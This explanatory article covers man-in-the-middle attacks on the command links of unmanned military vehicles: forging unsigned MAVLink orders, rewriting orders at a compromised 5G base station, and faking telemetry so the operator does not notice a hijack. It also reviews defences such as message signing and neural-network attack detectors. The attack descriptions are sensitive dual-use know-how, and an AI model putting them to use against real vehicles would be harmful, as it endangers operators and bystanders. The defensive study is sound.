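# Man-in-the-middle attacks on the command links of unmanned military vehicles, and why AI systems may obey false commands

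## The command link and the man-in-the-middle attacker

An unmanned military vehicle takes orders from an operator who may be a few hundred meters or several thousand kilometers away. The orders and the vehicle's reports travel over a two-way channel called the command link. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone on the path between operator and vehicle reads, alters, blocks or adds messages, while the equipment at each end treats what arrives as coming from the other. Suppose an operator sees danger ahead of a ground robot and orders it to turn back. The attacker blocks that message and sends an order to continue, which the robot obeys. The attacker also sends the operator false position reports that show the robot returning, so the operator has no reason to repeat the order.

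Researchers at Charles Sturt University and the University of South Australia trained a neural network to recognize man-in-the-middle attacks and tested it on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle (UniSA, 2023). How such an attack works depends on what is sent over the link and what the vehicle does with it.

### From the ground station to the wheels and back

The operator works at a ground station, which consists of a computer, a radio and a program for planning and steering missions. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes the parts of a typical off-the-shelf drone, and a ground robot has close equivalents. When the operator clicks on a map or moves a stick, the program writes the order into a short digital message and the radio transmits it. A receiver on the vehicle passes the message to the autopilot, the onboard software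 that turns orders into movement and keeps the vehicle stable. The autopilot reads its gyroscopes, accelerometers, compass and satellite-positioning receiver, calculates how far the vehicle's motion differs from the order, and adjusts the motors. The vehicle then sends telemetry back to the ground station, including its position, battery charge, sensor readings and often live video.

The link may have several hops or use a medium other than radio. *SoK*, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's survey of 1,899 studies on the security of unmanned vehicles, lists direct radio, Wi-Fi and cellular networks, satellites, laser beams, fiber-optic tethers and, for underwater vehicles, sound. A fiber tether is immune to radio jamming, but someone who reaches the cable can tap it or splice in a device. A cellular or satellite link runs through base stations, gateways and modems that the operator may not control,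 and a man-in-the-middle attacker could operate from any of them.

The operator chooses each order based on the telemetry, so an attacker who falsifies the telemetry can steer the vehicle without forging an order. If false reports put a robot two meters to the left of its true position, the operator will steer right to correct it and drive it off the right side of the road. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), a hijacked robot carried out unauthorized actions while the victim's display continued to show the normal task.

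### Where the vehicle's decisions come from

How much damage one false message can do depends on the decision system, the software that chooses the vehicle's actions based on commands and sensor data. Under direct remote control there is hardly any such software, because the operator decides and the autopilot only keeps the vehicle steady. The ground station sends a rapid stream of small corrections without waiting for replies. A forged correction lasts only until the next genuine one, so the attacker has to keep forging them or block the operator's stream.

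A vehicle that follows waypoints needs far fewer messages. The operator uploads a list of positions for it to follow, often with speeds, actions and a geofence (a boundary that the software does not let the vehicle cross). *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) calls a drone automatic once it can carry out such a plan without human intervention. One altered list changes the whole journey, and the attacker can leave after the upload. The upload may take place before departure, over a maintenance cable. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh point out that vehicles in remote or contested areas may then run on that plan for long periods with little contact.

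Other vehicles receive only a goal and plan the route themselves. The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center has developed navigation software that lets a vehicle start without a map and draw its own as it slowly explores, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. The software showed promise in experiments, though not every vehicle has it, and in some trials one vehicle shared its map with others. Forging a goal requires the least work from an attacker, because the vehicle's planner then finds a route around obstacles to a place the operator never meant it to go. The planner also relies on its map, its estimate of the vehicle's position and sometimes messages from other vehicles. An attacker can misdirect the vehicle by falsifying any of these, without changing the order.

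### MAVLink and ROS

MAVLink, which Lorenz Meier released in early 2009, is an open message format for commanding drones and receiving their telemetry. It suits slow and noisy radio links. According to MAVLink's developer guide, version 2 adds only 12 bytes of overhead to each message, and up to 255 vehicles, ground stations and other devices can share a network. MAVLink's *Protocol Overview* explains that telemetry is broadcast, while missions and settings are sent to a named recipient and retransmitted if necessary to ensure they arrive. Each message also carries a checksum, a number computed from its contents, which lets the receiver discard messages damaged by radio noise. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker can just as easily compute a correct one for a false message. A cryptographic signature would prevent it, but signing is optional, and the PX4 autopilot's *MAVLink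 Messaging* warns that messages are unauthenticated by default.

Despite its name, ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a layer of software that separate programs, or nodes, use to exchange messages, mostly inside the vehicle. One node may handle the camera, another the map and another the steering. In ROS 2, the current generation, a node publishes data under a topic name, and every node that subscribes to that name receives it. A subscriber generally receives data without identifying which node published it, though it can find out, as the ROS 2 documentation page *Topics* explains. Engineers like this design because they can replace one sensor or program without changing the others. It also means that a steering node may act on a speed order from any node that publishes under the right name. ROS 2 checks that each field contains the right type of data, such as a number, but it does not automatically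 check that the number means what it is supposed to mean. ROS 2 offers encryption, authentication and access control, but all three are off by default.

Both systems are used outside hobby projects and laboratories. The US Army has a military version of ROS, called ROS-M, and projects from convoy followers to the Robotic Combat Vehicle have used autonomy software that runs on it, according to the Army's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition*.

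### What each attack breaks

Security engineers classify attacks by the security property they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the messages, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed them, and availability means that the link works when the operator needs it. These definitions follow the US federal standard FIPS 199, as excerpted in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*. The standard treats authenticity as part of integrity. For command links, authentication is better listed separately, because an order can arrive unaltered but come from an attacker. Authentication here means proof that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it.

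| Attack | What the attacker does | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Listens to the link and sends nothing | Confidentiality |
| Jamming | Drowns the link in radio noise | Availability |
| Navigation spoofing | Sends counterfeit satellite-positioning signals | Authentication and integrity of the position signal; the command link stays intact |
| Replay | Records a genuine message and sends it again later | Authentication, because the old message passes for a new one |
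| Impersonation from outside the path | Sends forged orders alongside the operator's real ones | Authentication |
| Man-in-the-middle | Reads, alters, blocks or adds messages in both directions | Potentially all four |

Jamming can cut off the robot in the opening scene, but it cannot order the robot to drive on. A robot that loses its link stops, continues, or returns to its starting point, depending on what its programmers chose. An attacker may want that response. Jamming can also help an attacker take control of a drone. Shrestha and colleagues describe how it can break the pairing between a drone and its controller, which lets the attacker connect another controller.

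Navigation spoofing misleads a vehicle about its position without altering its orders, so protecting the command link does not prevent it. Civilian satellite-positioning signals are unencrypted, and a receiver that picks up a slightly stronger counterfeit will use it to compute its position. If the operator orders the vehicle to a crossroads, the order arrives unaltered, but the vehicle goes somewhere else because its estimate of its own position is wrong.

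Replay defeats any check that tests only whether a message is intact and whether the right sender wrote it. An order to advance that was recorded yesterday and sent again today passes both tests, because it is an exact copy of a real order. The lecture notes *Security Models Lecture 3 Passive Intruder* (2021) therefore class replay as a failure of freshness and list it separately from the man-in-the-middle attack. To make the recording, the attacker needs only a receiver within range, and does not have to be on the path or able to read the message.

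Impersonation from outside the path between operator and vehicle is the attack most similar to a man-in-the-middle attack. The impostor transmits forged orders from within radio range, but the operator's orders still reach the vehicle and its true telemetry still reaches the operator. The vehicle therefore receives contradictory orders, and the operator can watch it veer off. An attacker on the path can remove both clues by blocking the real orders and replacing the real telemetry. The glossary entry *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the attack by this position between the two parties, and also covers an attacker who intercepts the data without changing it.

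Man-in-the-middle attacks are probably not the usual way to attack a command link. In the literature that Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh surveyed, attackers commonly try to deny the command link, while attacks on navigation mostly use deception. Their survey leaves out classified and proprietary military work, so the proportions in military use could differ.

### The attacker that designers assume

A designer cannot know where an enemy will be or what equipment the enemy will have, so security research assumes a very strong attacker and asks which systems would remain secure. The standard model of this attacker comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Their "saboteur" can obtain any message that passes through the network, then alter it, replay it, hold it back or replace it with another. The saboteur is also a legitimate user of the network, who can start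 a conversation with any other user and be contacted by any of them. The model assumes that the saboteur cannot break the encryption and that each user's secret key stays with that user. According to the textbook chapter *The Dolev-Yao model*, virtually all later work in the field has used this intruder.

Dolev and Yao showed that a protocol can fail even when its ciphers are perfect. In one of their examples, A encrypts a secret so that only B can read it, and sends it with both names attached in plain text. B confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for whoever the message names as its sender. A saboteur intercepts the message, replaces A's name with the saboteur's own, and passes it on. The saboteur can then read B's reply without having broken a cipher. Moving the sender's name inside the encrypted part fixes the fault, and Dolev and Yao proved the corrected version secure against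 anything their saboteur could do. Adding one more layer of encryption to that version makes it breakable again. Encrypting a command link therefore does not by itself establish who sent an order.

The Dolev–Yao model fits a battlefield imperfectly. It can't help with availability, since an attacker who can drop every message can always silence the link. It also assumes that secret keys stay secret, but armies lose equipment. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a protected command system for army vehicles. It assumes a Dolev–Yao attacker who can also capture vehicles and ground stations and extract their keys. Until someone revokes those keys, orders forged with them pass every cryptographic check. Few real attackers can hear and control every message, as the model assumes, but this assumption is safe because a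 protocol that withstands the Dolev–Yao attacker will also withstand a weaker one with the same aims.

### Why military links are hard to protect

Rebolo and colleagues compared the bandwidth and delay between computers connected through Wi-Fi and then through Rohde & Schwarz HR-5000H tactical radios, with the radios' own security functions switched on. Wi-Fi carried tens of megabits per second, and a message and its answer took about 5.5 milliseconds. The radios carried 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits per second, and the same exchange took 839 to 968 milliseconds. A robot driving at 5 meters per second covers more than 4 meters in that time. They report a difference of two orders of magnitude in both bandwidth and delay. That is right for delay, but by their own figures the bandwidth difference is closer to four orders of magnitude.

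At 4 kilobits per second, every added byte takes two milliseconds to send, so a message authentication code, the short tag that lets a receiver check an order, uses capacity that the order itself needs. Setting up a protected connection also takes several exchanges in each direction. Between a command post and a ground station, setup took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 16 seconds over the radios. Rebolo and colleagues therefore recommend such radios for traffic between command posts and ground stations, and faster links for steering the vehicle.

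Interference makes attacks harder to spot. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh found much the same signs of compromise on radio, optical, acoustic and cable links: lost or damaged messages, repeated reconnections, and sudden jumps in delay. Hills, weather and friendly transmitters can cause these too, so they are suspicious mainly when the vehicle's own movements do not explain them. A backup link can make the vehicle easier to attack, because an attacker may jam the well-protected link until the vehicle falls back on a weaker one.

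Armies also buy commercial vehicles because they are cheap and quick to obtain. These vehicles come with civilian protocols and control programs, so the army has to add protection around software that others wrote for a less hostile setting.

Handover between operators creates a different problem. One unit may launch a drone and another take it over in flight. The vehicle then has to start obeying a ground station that previously had no authority over it, which is also what an impostor wants, and it may have to stop obeying the previous station. Encrypting the radio link keeps outsiders off the channel, but, as Rebolo and colleagues observe, it cannot prevent a captured or misbehaving ground station from sending unauthorized commands. The vehicle needs authorization rules that specify which station may give which commands, and any change to those rules has to cross the same slow network.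 In the researchers' trials, withdrawing one station's rights and connecting another took about 0.3 seconds when every link ran over Wi-Fi, and between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds when the command post reached the ground station by tactical radio. Those times exclude the commander's delay in ordering the change, which they did not measure.

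## How an attacker takes the operator's place

A vehicle's software has no direct way to verify who sent an order, so it checks the messages it receives and carries out any order that passes. To replace the operator, an attacker therefore needs messages that will pass those checks and a place from which they can reach the vehicle. That place may be within radio range of an unprotected link, at a relay that forwards traffic for both ends, or inside the vehicle's own network. Radio range is the easiest to reach, but cryptography on the link can shut an attacker out there. Relays and onboard components are harder to take over, but an attacker who controls one may already be past that protection.

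### Why a checksum does not stop forgery

A MAVLink vehicle that does not use signatures relies on a checksum to detect altered messages, but an attacker who changes a message can also recompute its checksum. In a simplified example, an order sends a robot to grid square 3, 4 and carries the sum of the two numbers, 7, as its checksum. If radio noise turns the 3 into a 5, the receiver adds 5 and 4, gets 9 instead of 7, and discards the message. An attacker who wants the robot in square 5, 4 changes the 3 to a 5 and the 7 to a 9. The receiver's sum then matches the checksum, and the robot drives to the wrong square.

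MAVLink's actual formula is more complex and produces a 16-bit number, so only about one randomly garbled message in 65,000 would pass by chance. But the formula is public and uses no secret, so the same trick works on a real message. MAVLink's *Packet Serialization* describes the checksum as a way to detect corruption. It also allows a device that forwards a message to trim surplus zeros from the end and calculate a new checksum, so a checksum can change in transit without an attack.

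Each message also carries a number that identifies its sender and a counter that goes up by one each time. The number is used to tell apart devices on a shared network, and the counter to detect lost messages. The sender fills in both, so neither proves who sent the message. An attacker who has listened to an unencrypted link can copy the operator's number and continue the count.

As early as 1985, the National Bureau of Standards' *Computer Data Authentication* warned that an adversary who knows how an error-detecting code works can modify the data and then generate the correct code for it. One of its examples was an instruction changed from "do" to "do not". Its remedy was to add a secret key to the calculation, as modern message authentication codes do.

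The 1985 standard also states that the code reveals only changes made after it is computed. If malicious software on a ground station alters an order before the station computes the code, the vehicle receives a false order with a valid code.

### Within radio range

To forge orders from nearby, an attacker needs a compatible transmitter, a signal strong enough to reach the vehicle, and knowledge of the message format, which is public for MAVLink. The attacker does not need to break into anything or steal a key, because an unprotected receiver checks that the message has a known format and a correct checksum, but not whether the sender holds a secret that only the operator should have.

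In *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) studied how such orders pass through ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million vehicles, according to its developers. For the analysis, dated December 2025, they read the code, traced commands from the receiver to the motors, and ran the autopilot in simulation and on drone hardware. They found that forged orders get in because MAVLink 1 has no authentication and signing in MAVLink 2 is optional and "often disabled". Without signing, the vehicle cannot verify where a message came from. The researchers give no figure for how often operators leave it off.

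The PX4 autopilot also leaves signing off by default and has the same gap. A US government vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), lists this as missing authentication for a critical function. The government's response team for industrial control systems rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Part of the reason may be that an unauthenticated sender can use a message that gives interactive access to the autopilot's own computer, which allows much more than steering.

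Once ArduPilot has accepted a destination, it treats a forged one like a genuine one. It subtracts the measured position from the target and flies the aircraft to reduce the difference. About 50 times a second, one control loop turns this difference into a desired speed. Faster loops turn that speed into a tilt of the aircraft, and the tilt into motor power. These loops, with limits on acceleration and tilt, keep the flight stable and smooth even when the destination is forged.

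ArduPilot's built-in fault detection is of little help against forged commands because its designers wrote it to catch malfunctions. Its crash detector, for example, triggers only when the actual direction of thrust differs from the desired direction by more than 30 degrees, and several other conditions hold, for at least two seconds. A drone that correctly follows a forged order shows no such difference. Konapalli and colleagues observe that drone controllers typically treat commands and sensor inputs as trustworthy.

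Besides destinations, an attacker can forge the new missions, stick movements and settings that the same link carries. One setting is the point to which the vehicle returns if it loses contact. Moving that point has no visible effect until the vehicle loses contact and its safety function takes it to the wrong place. Other settings determine how large a fault must be before the autopilot reacts, so an attacker who raises those thresholds can hide the effects of a later attack.

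Konapalli and colleagues outline these manipulations but leave measuring them to future work, so their analysis is better evidence that the software would accept them than of how often they would succeed. They cite J. A. Marty's 2014 thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, which used a real ArduPilot system and showed that injected messages could compromise drones in flight. They also cite 2018 tests by Kwon and colleagues, which showed that false messages could disable a mission or leave a drone hovering partway through it.

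An impostor who is not on the path between the operator and the vehicle has to compete with the operator, whose orders still arrive. Shrestha and colleagues describe how an attacker can avoid this on Wi-Fi links by forging a disconnection notice to push the device off the network, then posing as the controller while the device tries to reconnect. Stronger identity checks when a device joins the network will stop some of these attempts, but they fail if the attacker can guess or steal the secret they rely on.

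*Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints* (2025) considers an attacker who has stolen an authorized drone's digital certificate and uses it to impersonate that drone with an unregistered one. The ground station checks the identity and certificate, and both are valid, but it cannot check that the certificate came from the aircraft it belongs to. The operator could then receive position and sensor reports from a drone that is not part of the mission. The study assumes the theft and does not show how an attacker would carry it out.

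### At a trusted relay

Messages to distant vehicles usually pass through a relay, such as a base station, a satellite gateway or another drone. To attack at this point, an attacker must control the relay or a device that the network has accepted as one. Security engineers call a trusted part under an attacker's control a compromised component. The receiver may check that a message arrived over an encrypted connection from a recognized relay without checking that the relay forwarded the message it was given.

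The weakness comes from encrypting each stretch of the route separately. Each relay decrypts the order, routes it, and encrypts it again for the next stretch. Eavesdroppers between relays cannot read the order, but the relay holds it in readable form. If nothing else protects the order, an attacker who controls the relay can change it.

An attacker does not always have to break into existing equipment. In networks where vehicles forward each other's messages, a malicious device can announce that it has the shortest route to the ground station. Shrestha and colleagues explain that other devices then send their traffic through it, and it can drop or alter what it receives. The same survey describes a relay attack, in which the attacker passes on an authorized sender's signal unchanged. Car thieves use this method with wireless keys. The car's identity check succeeds because the signal comes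 from the authorized key, even though the owner may be far away.

Networks with several links are open to further attacks. Rout and Kumar point out that an attacker can record a valid command on one link and replay it on another if the drone does not check that the command is new. An attacker may also be able to force the two ends to use an older protocol that lacks modern protection, if both still accept it. Equipment often accepts older protocols so that it can communicate with older devices.

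### A 5G base station that rewrote orders

Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested the relay position on a drone command link over 5G. Mobile networks suit drones that fly beyond the operator's sight because the networks cover large areas and can hand a moving aircraft from one base station to the next. An order travels by radio from the ground station to a nearby base station, through the network's core, and out through another base station to the drone.

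5G can encrypt the radio part of the order's route, but that encryption ends at the base station, which decrypts the order and repackages it for the core network. The order is readable inside the base station unless the ground station has encrypted it separately. The 5G standards also include a check for changes to user data, but it is optional, and network operators often leave it off to save computing power.

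The researchers set up two simulated base stations, one for the drone and one for the ground station. They gave the attacker full control of the ground station's base station, which the core network still treated as legitimate. Every order to the drone passed through this base station. Software on it read the drone's position reports and searched for navigation orders. In each navigation order, it replaced the destination with a displacement the attacker had chosen, then forwarded the order.

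The simulated drone followed the altered order. The connection stayed up, and the session looked normal from the ground station. The attacker had not broken a radio key or exploited a fault in the drone's software. 5G's procedures for authorizing and pairing drones and controllers would not have prevented this attack, because the drone and controller were the right ones and the procedures do not protect the content of an order after the base station has decrypted it.

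Sonaglio and colleagues then tried two defenses. They first encrypted the next segment, between the base station and the core network. This had no effect, because the base station changed the order before that encryption began, so the false order still reached the core.

Next they turned on MAVLink signing at the ground station and the drone. The drone rejected the altered orders and accepted only those the ground station had validly signed. The two defenses differ in where the keys are. The base station helps encrypt the next segment, so its owner, or an attacker who controls it, can encrypt a false order. The signing key is kept at the two ends of the command link, and the base station never has it.

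Signing added no noticeable delay. In three five-minute runs with signing and three without, orders took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive either way. Signing would add more delay on slow military radios. At 4 kilobits per second, the 13 bytes of a MAVLink signature would add about 26 milliseconds to each message.

Signing also created a new way for the operator to lose control. When the researchers set the ground station's clock back to January 1, 2020, the drone rejected the station's genuine orders. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* requires each signature on a link to contain a later time than the one before, which helps the receiver recognize replayed messages but also makes a new order with an old date look like a replay. Units that rely on signing therefore have to keep their clocks right, possibly while an enemy tries to disrupt them. Rebolo and colleagues include an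 attacker who disturbs clocks among the threats to their own command system.

The experiment used a simulated radio network with no radio hardware, so delays on a real network would differ. Scripts stood in for a full autopilot and exchanged the orders and reports, so the test shows that a false order arrived and took effect in the simulation, but not how a real aircraft would have flown. The researchers started with the attacker already in control of the base station. They do not claim that gaining this control is easy, and they did not test whether a network operator's monitoring would detect it.

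They used a commercial Nokia 5G core to check whether their assumptions about network layout were realistic, and did not try to break into it. A connected device could see some of the intermediate equipment on the way to the base stations. This makes an attack on that equipment plausible but does not show that one would succeed. The main finding depends little on these gaps because it follows from where the encryption ends.

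Another experiment in the study did use the Nokia equipment, and showed that an attacker can suppress some genuine orders without controlling a relay. A second device on the same network sent unwanted traffic toward the drone's connection. In one version, 12 of 210 orders went missing, and in another, which bounced the traffic off other equipment, 34 of 209 did. The drone and ground station stayed connected throughout, so an operator who looked only at the connection status would not notice the losses. Such losses could help an impostor who cannot block the operator's orders outright.

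### Inside the vehicle

To send false commands from inside the vehicle, an attacker needs a compromised component, such as an infected onboard computer or a device plugged into a maintenance port. Shrestha and colleagues describe several ways to get one, including altered software updates and parts tampered with during production or delivery. Another onboard program receives the commands. Like the steering node in ROS 2, it may check a message's format but not which component sent it. Researchers have tested attacks on military robots from inside the robots' own networks.

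Authentication on the radio link does not stop these messages, because they never cross it. In one of its signing modes, the PX4 autopilot rejects unsigned orders that arrive by radio but accepts them over a USB cable. This is convenient for technicians, but it also lets a compromised computer on that cable send orders without a key. A stricter mode requires signatures on the cable too, but PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that even then, someone with physical access to the vehicle's memory card can read or change the key.

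The attacker may not need to forge an order. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), the attacker sends messages over the internal wiring that connects a drone's sensors to its controller. These messages reconfigure a sensor so that it supplies misleading values, without alerting the program that uses them. In the experiments, this could completely stall the calculation that estimates the drone's position and motion from its combined sensor readings. The controller then stopped computing corrections.

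An attacker could also alter orders inside the ground station. Rebolo and colleagues protect commercial vehicles by placing a small program between the operator's control software and the radio, and a matching one on the vehicle. The programs wrap each MAVLink message in a protected one and unwrap it at the other end. Neither the control software nor the autopilot needs modification, which makes the system practical. But the control software would also work normally with a malicious program in the same place. If that program changed an order before the protective program wrapped it, the vehicle would accept the altered order as authentic.

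### When orders and reports are both false

Sonaglio and colleagues describe rewriting the drone's orders but not its position reports, so a person watching a map might have seen the drone heading the wrong way. False telemetry hides the change of course only if it matches what the operator expects.

*Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes how an attacker can take the operator's place in an industrial plant. The attacker reads the operator's order and simulates the measurements the equipment would produce if it obeyed. The attacker then alters the order and replaces the real measurements with the simulated ones. This requires access to traffic in both directions and a good model of how the equipment responds. If the model is accurate enough, the false measurements match those the operator would have seen without an attack.

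Suppose the operator of a ground robot orders it to turn left at a junction, and the attacker changes the order to a right turn. The attacker then replaces the robot's position reports with false ones that show it on the left-hand road, moving at the speed it would have had there. If the operator orders a stop, the false reports have to show the robot stopping, whether or not it does. Live video makes the deception harder, because the pictures have to match the false position. A robot that reports only its position, speed and battery charge is easier to imitate.

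The operator now believes that the robot has obeyed, and each new report seems to confirm it. The robot's software has received an order that passed its checks, and its sensors show that it is carrying out that order correctly. Nothing prompts the operator or the software to raise an alarm, because the attacker controls all the information that passes between them. Signing messages in both directions would expose an attacker at a relay who lacks the keys, but not one who controls the ground station and can sign orders there. In that case the operator may learn the truth only from a source outside the link, such as a soldier who sees the robot on the wrong road.

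## False commands tested on two military robots

Two research teams have sent false messages to military ground robots and published the results. In Australia, Fendy Santoso and Anthony Finn used a GVR-BOT, a small US Army research robot. In Norway, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) attacked a THeMIS, a much larger tracked vehicle made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. Both teams began inside the robot's own network, so they tested what false messages can do there but not how an enemy would get them in.

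### Replacing the GVR-BOT's movement orders

The GVR-BOT is a rebuilt PackBot, a small tracked robot. U.S. Army engineers replaced the electronics and software in about 20 PackBots with government-owned designs so that Army laboratories could change any part, according to the Army's *GVR-Bots to Act as Research Platforms* (2014). The robot weighs about 12 kilograms without its battery and flippers and drives at up to 2 meters per second. UniSA described it as a replica of a combat vehicle, which suggests a much larger machine.

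The robot runs ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2. A central program keeps a list of which nodes publish and receive each kind of message. A node that needs driving orders queries this program to find the node that publishes them, then connects to it directly. ROS 1 does not encrypt the messages, and the receiving node cannot verify who wrote them.

In Santoso and Finn's *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, the operator gives orders with a handheld controller, and the ground station sends them to the robot over Wi-Fi. One node on the robot turns each order into a desired forward speed and turning rate, and a second node drives the motors to match. Between these two nodes, the attack replaced the desired speed and turning rate with data from the node that processes the robot's motion sensor.

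About 300 seconds into the recording, the robot stopped responding to the controller. The operator's orders still reached the robot but no longer reached the node that drives the motors. The same message carries both speed and turning rate, so replacing it disabled all movement.

The replacement data came from the motion-sensor node's log output, according to the paper's diagram, and was not a driving order. Santoso and Finn write that an attacker in the same position could also send false orders and change the robot's path, but they did not demonstrate this. They demonstrated a loss of control, which an enemy could also cause by jamming. Unlike jamming, this attack left the connection working, and the robot's data kept reaching the computer that recorded it.

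That second computer recorded the robot's internal messages by subscribing to them over the Wi-Fi, so the robot's internal network was not confined to the robot in this setup. The researchers did not try to hide the attack from the operator, who would soon have noticed that the robot was not responding.

### Turning the robot's data into images

Santoso and Finn wanted software to detect the attack without relying on the operator. They recorded data every 0.1 seconds for 600 seconds, which gave 6,000 samples, about half of them from before the attack. Each sample contained 33 values. Three described the battery, and twelve described the two motors and tracks, including their currents, speeds and temperatures. Another twelve gave the robot's velocity, acceleration, orientation and turning rate. The last six were the velocities and turning rates the operator had ordered.

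None of the 33 values describes a message's sender, size or timing, although the researchers call this data network traffic. The detector therefore monitored the robot's behavior and its orders, and could identify a false message only by its effect on them.

To use a neural network designed for images, they first scaled each value x to between −1 and 1:

scaled value = −1 + 2 × (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

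The researchers rescaled each of the 33 variables, so that a motor temperature halfway between its lowest and highest values, for example, became 0. They then turned the numbers into colors to make images in which each row shows one variable and each column shows one moment. A convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over an image to find patterns, labeled each image as normal or as an attack.

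A single odd image could cause a false alarm, so the researchers made the system accept a decision only when three consecutive images supported it. They also tried longer windows, in which each image covered several samples.

| Samples in each image | False-positive rate without the vote | False-positive rate with the vote | Time covered by three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3 seconds |
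| 2 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.9 seconds |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0% | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0% | 3 seconds |

The detector missed no attack samples in any of these versions. Overlapping windows did worse than separate ones. With two samples in each image, overlap raised the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 5.6%, probably because consecutive images then share much of their information.

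The researchers compared their neural network with two older methods, judging each sample on its own without a vote, and the network was clearly better than both on this data. A support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two groups of data points, caught every attack sample, like the network, but wrongly flagged 15.5% of normal ones. The bag-of-features method, which describes an image by counting the small patterns in it, missed 6% of attack samples and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones.

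A false-positive rate of 1.6% would put the robot under false alarm for almost a minute of every hour of normal driving. The two zeros in the table are also uncertain. If the test contained 150 seconds of normal driving, as an even split of one recording would give, it had only about 150 normal images of ten samples each. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 2% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 150 independent normal images. Images from one continuous drive are not independent, so they provide even weaker evidence.

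### Whether the network learned the time

The attack began halfway through the recording, and some of the 33 inputs change steadily as a robot drives because its battery drains and its motors warm up. A network could therefore learn to output "attack" when the charge is low and the motors are warm, which would only show that it was late in the run. Santoso and Finn report no test for this, so this possibility comes from an analysis of their design and is not one of their findings.

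The scaling step could make slow changes easy to see. In the published plot, battery charge stays between about 60% and 80%. If the lowest and highest values in the formula came from the whole recording, scaling would stretch this modest decline across the full range from 1 to −1, and the battery's row would change color from the start of the recording to the end.

The researchers trained the network on the first half of each set of data and tested it on the rest. This presumably means the first half of the normal driving and the first half of the attack, because the network needed examples of both. In a 600-second recording, the training data would then cover seconds 0 to 150 and 300 to 450.

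A rule that labels every sample after 295 seconds as an attack classifies all the training data correctly. In the test, it detects every attack sample and mislabels only the last 5 seconds of normal driving, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. The published result for single samples was no missed attacks and 3.6% false positives.

The match could easily be a coincidence. Any cutoff between 150 and 300 seconds would fit the training data equally well, and the midpoint, 225 seconds, would wrongly flag half the normal driving in the test. Elapsed time alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though it may have contributed. The researchers also drove the robot indoors and outdoors, through at least nine kinds of movement. If the battery started at a different charge each time, no single charge level would separate normal driving from the attack. Motor temperature might even be a real sign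 of the attack, because motors cool down when they stop turning.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a 2020 paper on common errors in the field, calls this problem "spurious correlations", meaning patterns that separate the classes but have nothing to do with the security problem. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) measured the effect on data from internet-connected devices, in which each type of attack was recorded during a separate period. When they gave a detector based on decision trees the time of each connection, its score, an average of performance on normal and attack traffic, rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. With the same times, a neural network's score fell from 92.6% to 84.1%. Time can therefore be a powerful shortcut, but a neural network will not necessarily use it well.

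Drone detection has a similar problem. Researchers often cut a few radio recordings into many short pieces, then put pieces of the same recording in both the training and test data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) explains that a classifier can then succeed by recognizing the recording instead of the drone. Santoso and Finn kept training and test samples apart in time, but if the samples came from the same drives, they still shared a robot, surroundings and battery cycle.

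A few more recordings could settle the question for the GVR-BOT. The researchers could drive the robot for ten minutes without an attack and see whether alarms start halfway through. They could also begin attacks at random times, or stop one early and see whether the alarm stops too. Retraining the network without the battery and temperature rows would be even easier, because it needs no new driving.

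### Only one kind of attack

Even if the network learned nothing from elapsed time, it learned from only one attack, which was crude. Its most obvious sign was that the robot made a different movement from the one the operator ordered, or did not move at all. The network could compare the orders with the actual movement because both were among its 33 inputs.

This mismatch is a reasonable warning sign, but a broken motor or a jammed track can cause it too. Santoso and Finn studied this overlap between faults and attacks in a companion paper on the same robot, *A Data-Driven Cyber-Physical System Using Deep-Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). The robot ran under fault-tolerant conditions, meaning it could keep working despite faults, which makes normal and malicious operation harder to tell apart. They report high accuracy and reasonably few false positives here too.

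An attacker might avoid detection by changing the operator's orders before they reached the GVR-BOT, as the base station did in the 5G experiment. The robot would then carry out the false orders correctly, leaving no mismatch for a detector trained to look for one.

Attack detectors for industrial control systems can do badly on types of attack that were missing from their training. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) examined detectors of a kind that often scores above 99% when trained and tested on the same types of attack. When they left an attack type out of the training data, detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reported similar results. Detection rose steadily with the number of attack examples in training, which suggests that the detectors mostly memorized them.

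Man-in-the-middle attacks may be especially hard to recognize. Roy and Minu tested their detectors using only traffic behavior, such as volume and timing, without addresses or recording times. The tree-based detectors and the neural network caught more than 99.8% of the traffic that floods a device, but only about 36% of the traffic from ARP spoofing, a way of getting between two devices on a local network. Unlike most floods, traffic that an attacker forwards can look much like ordinary traffic.

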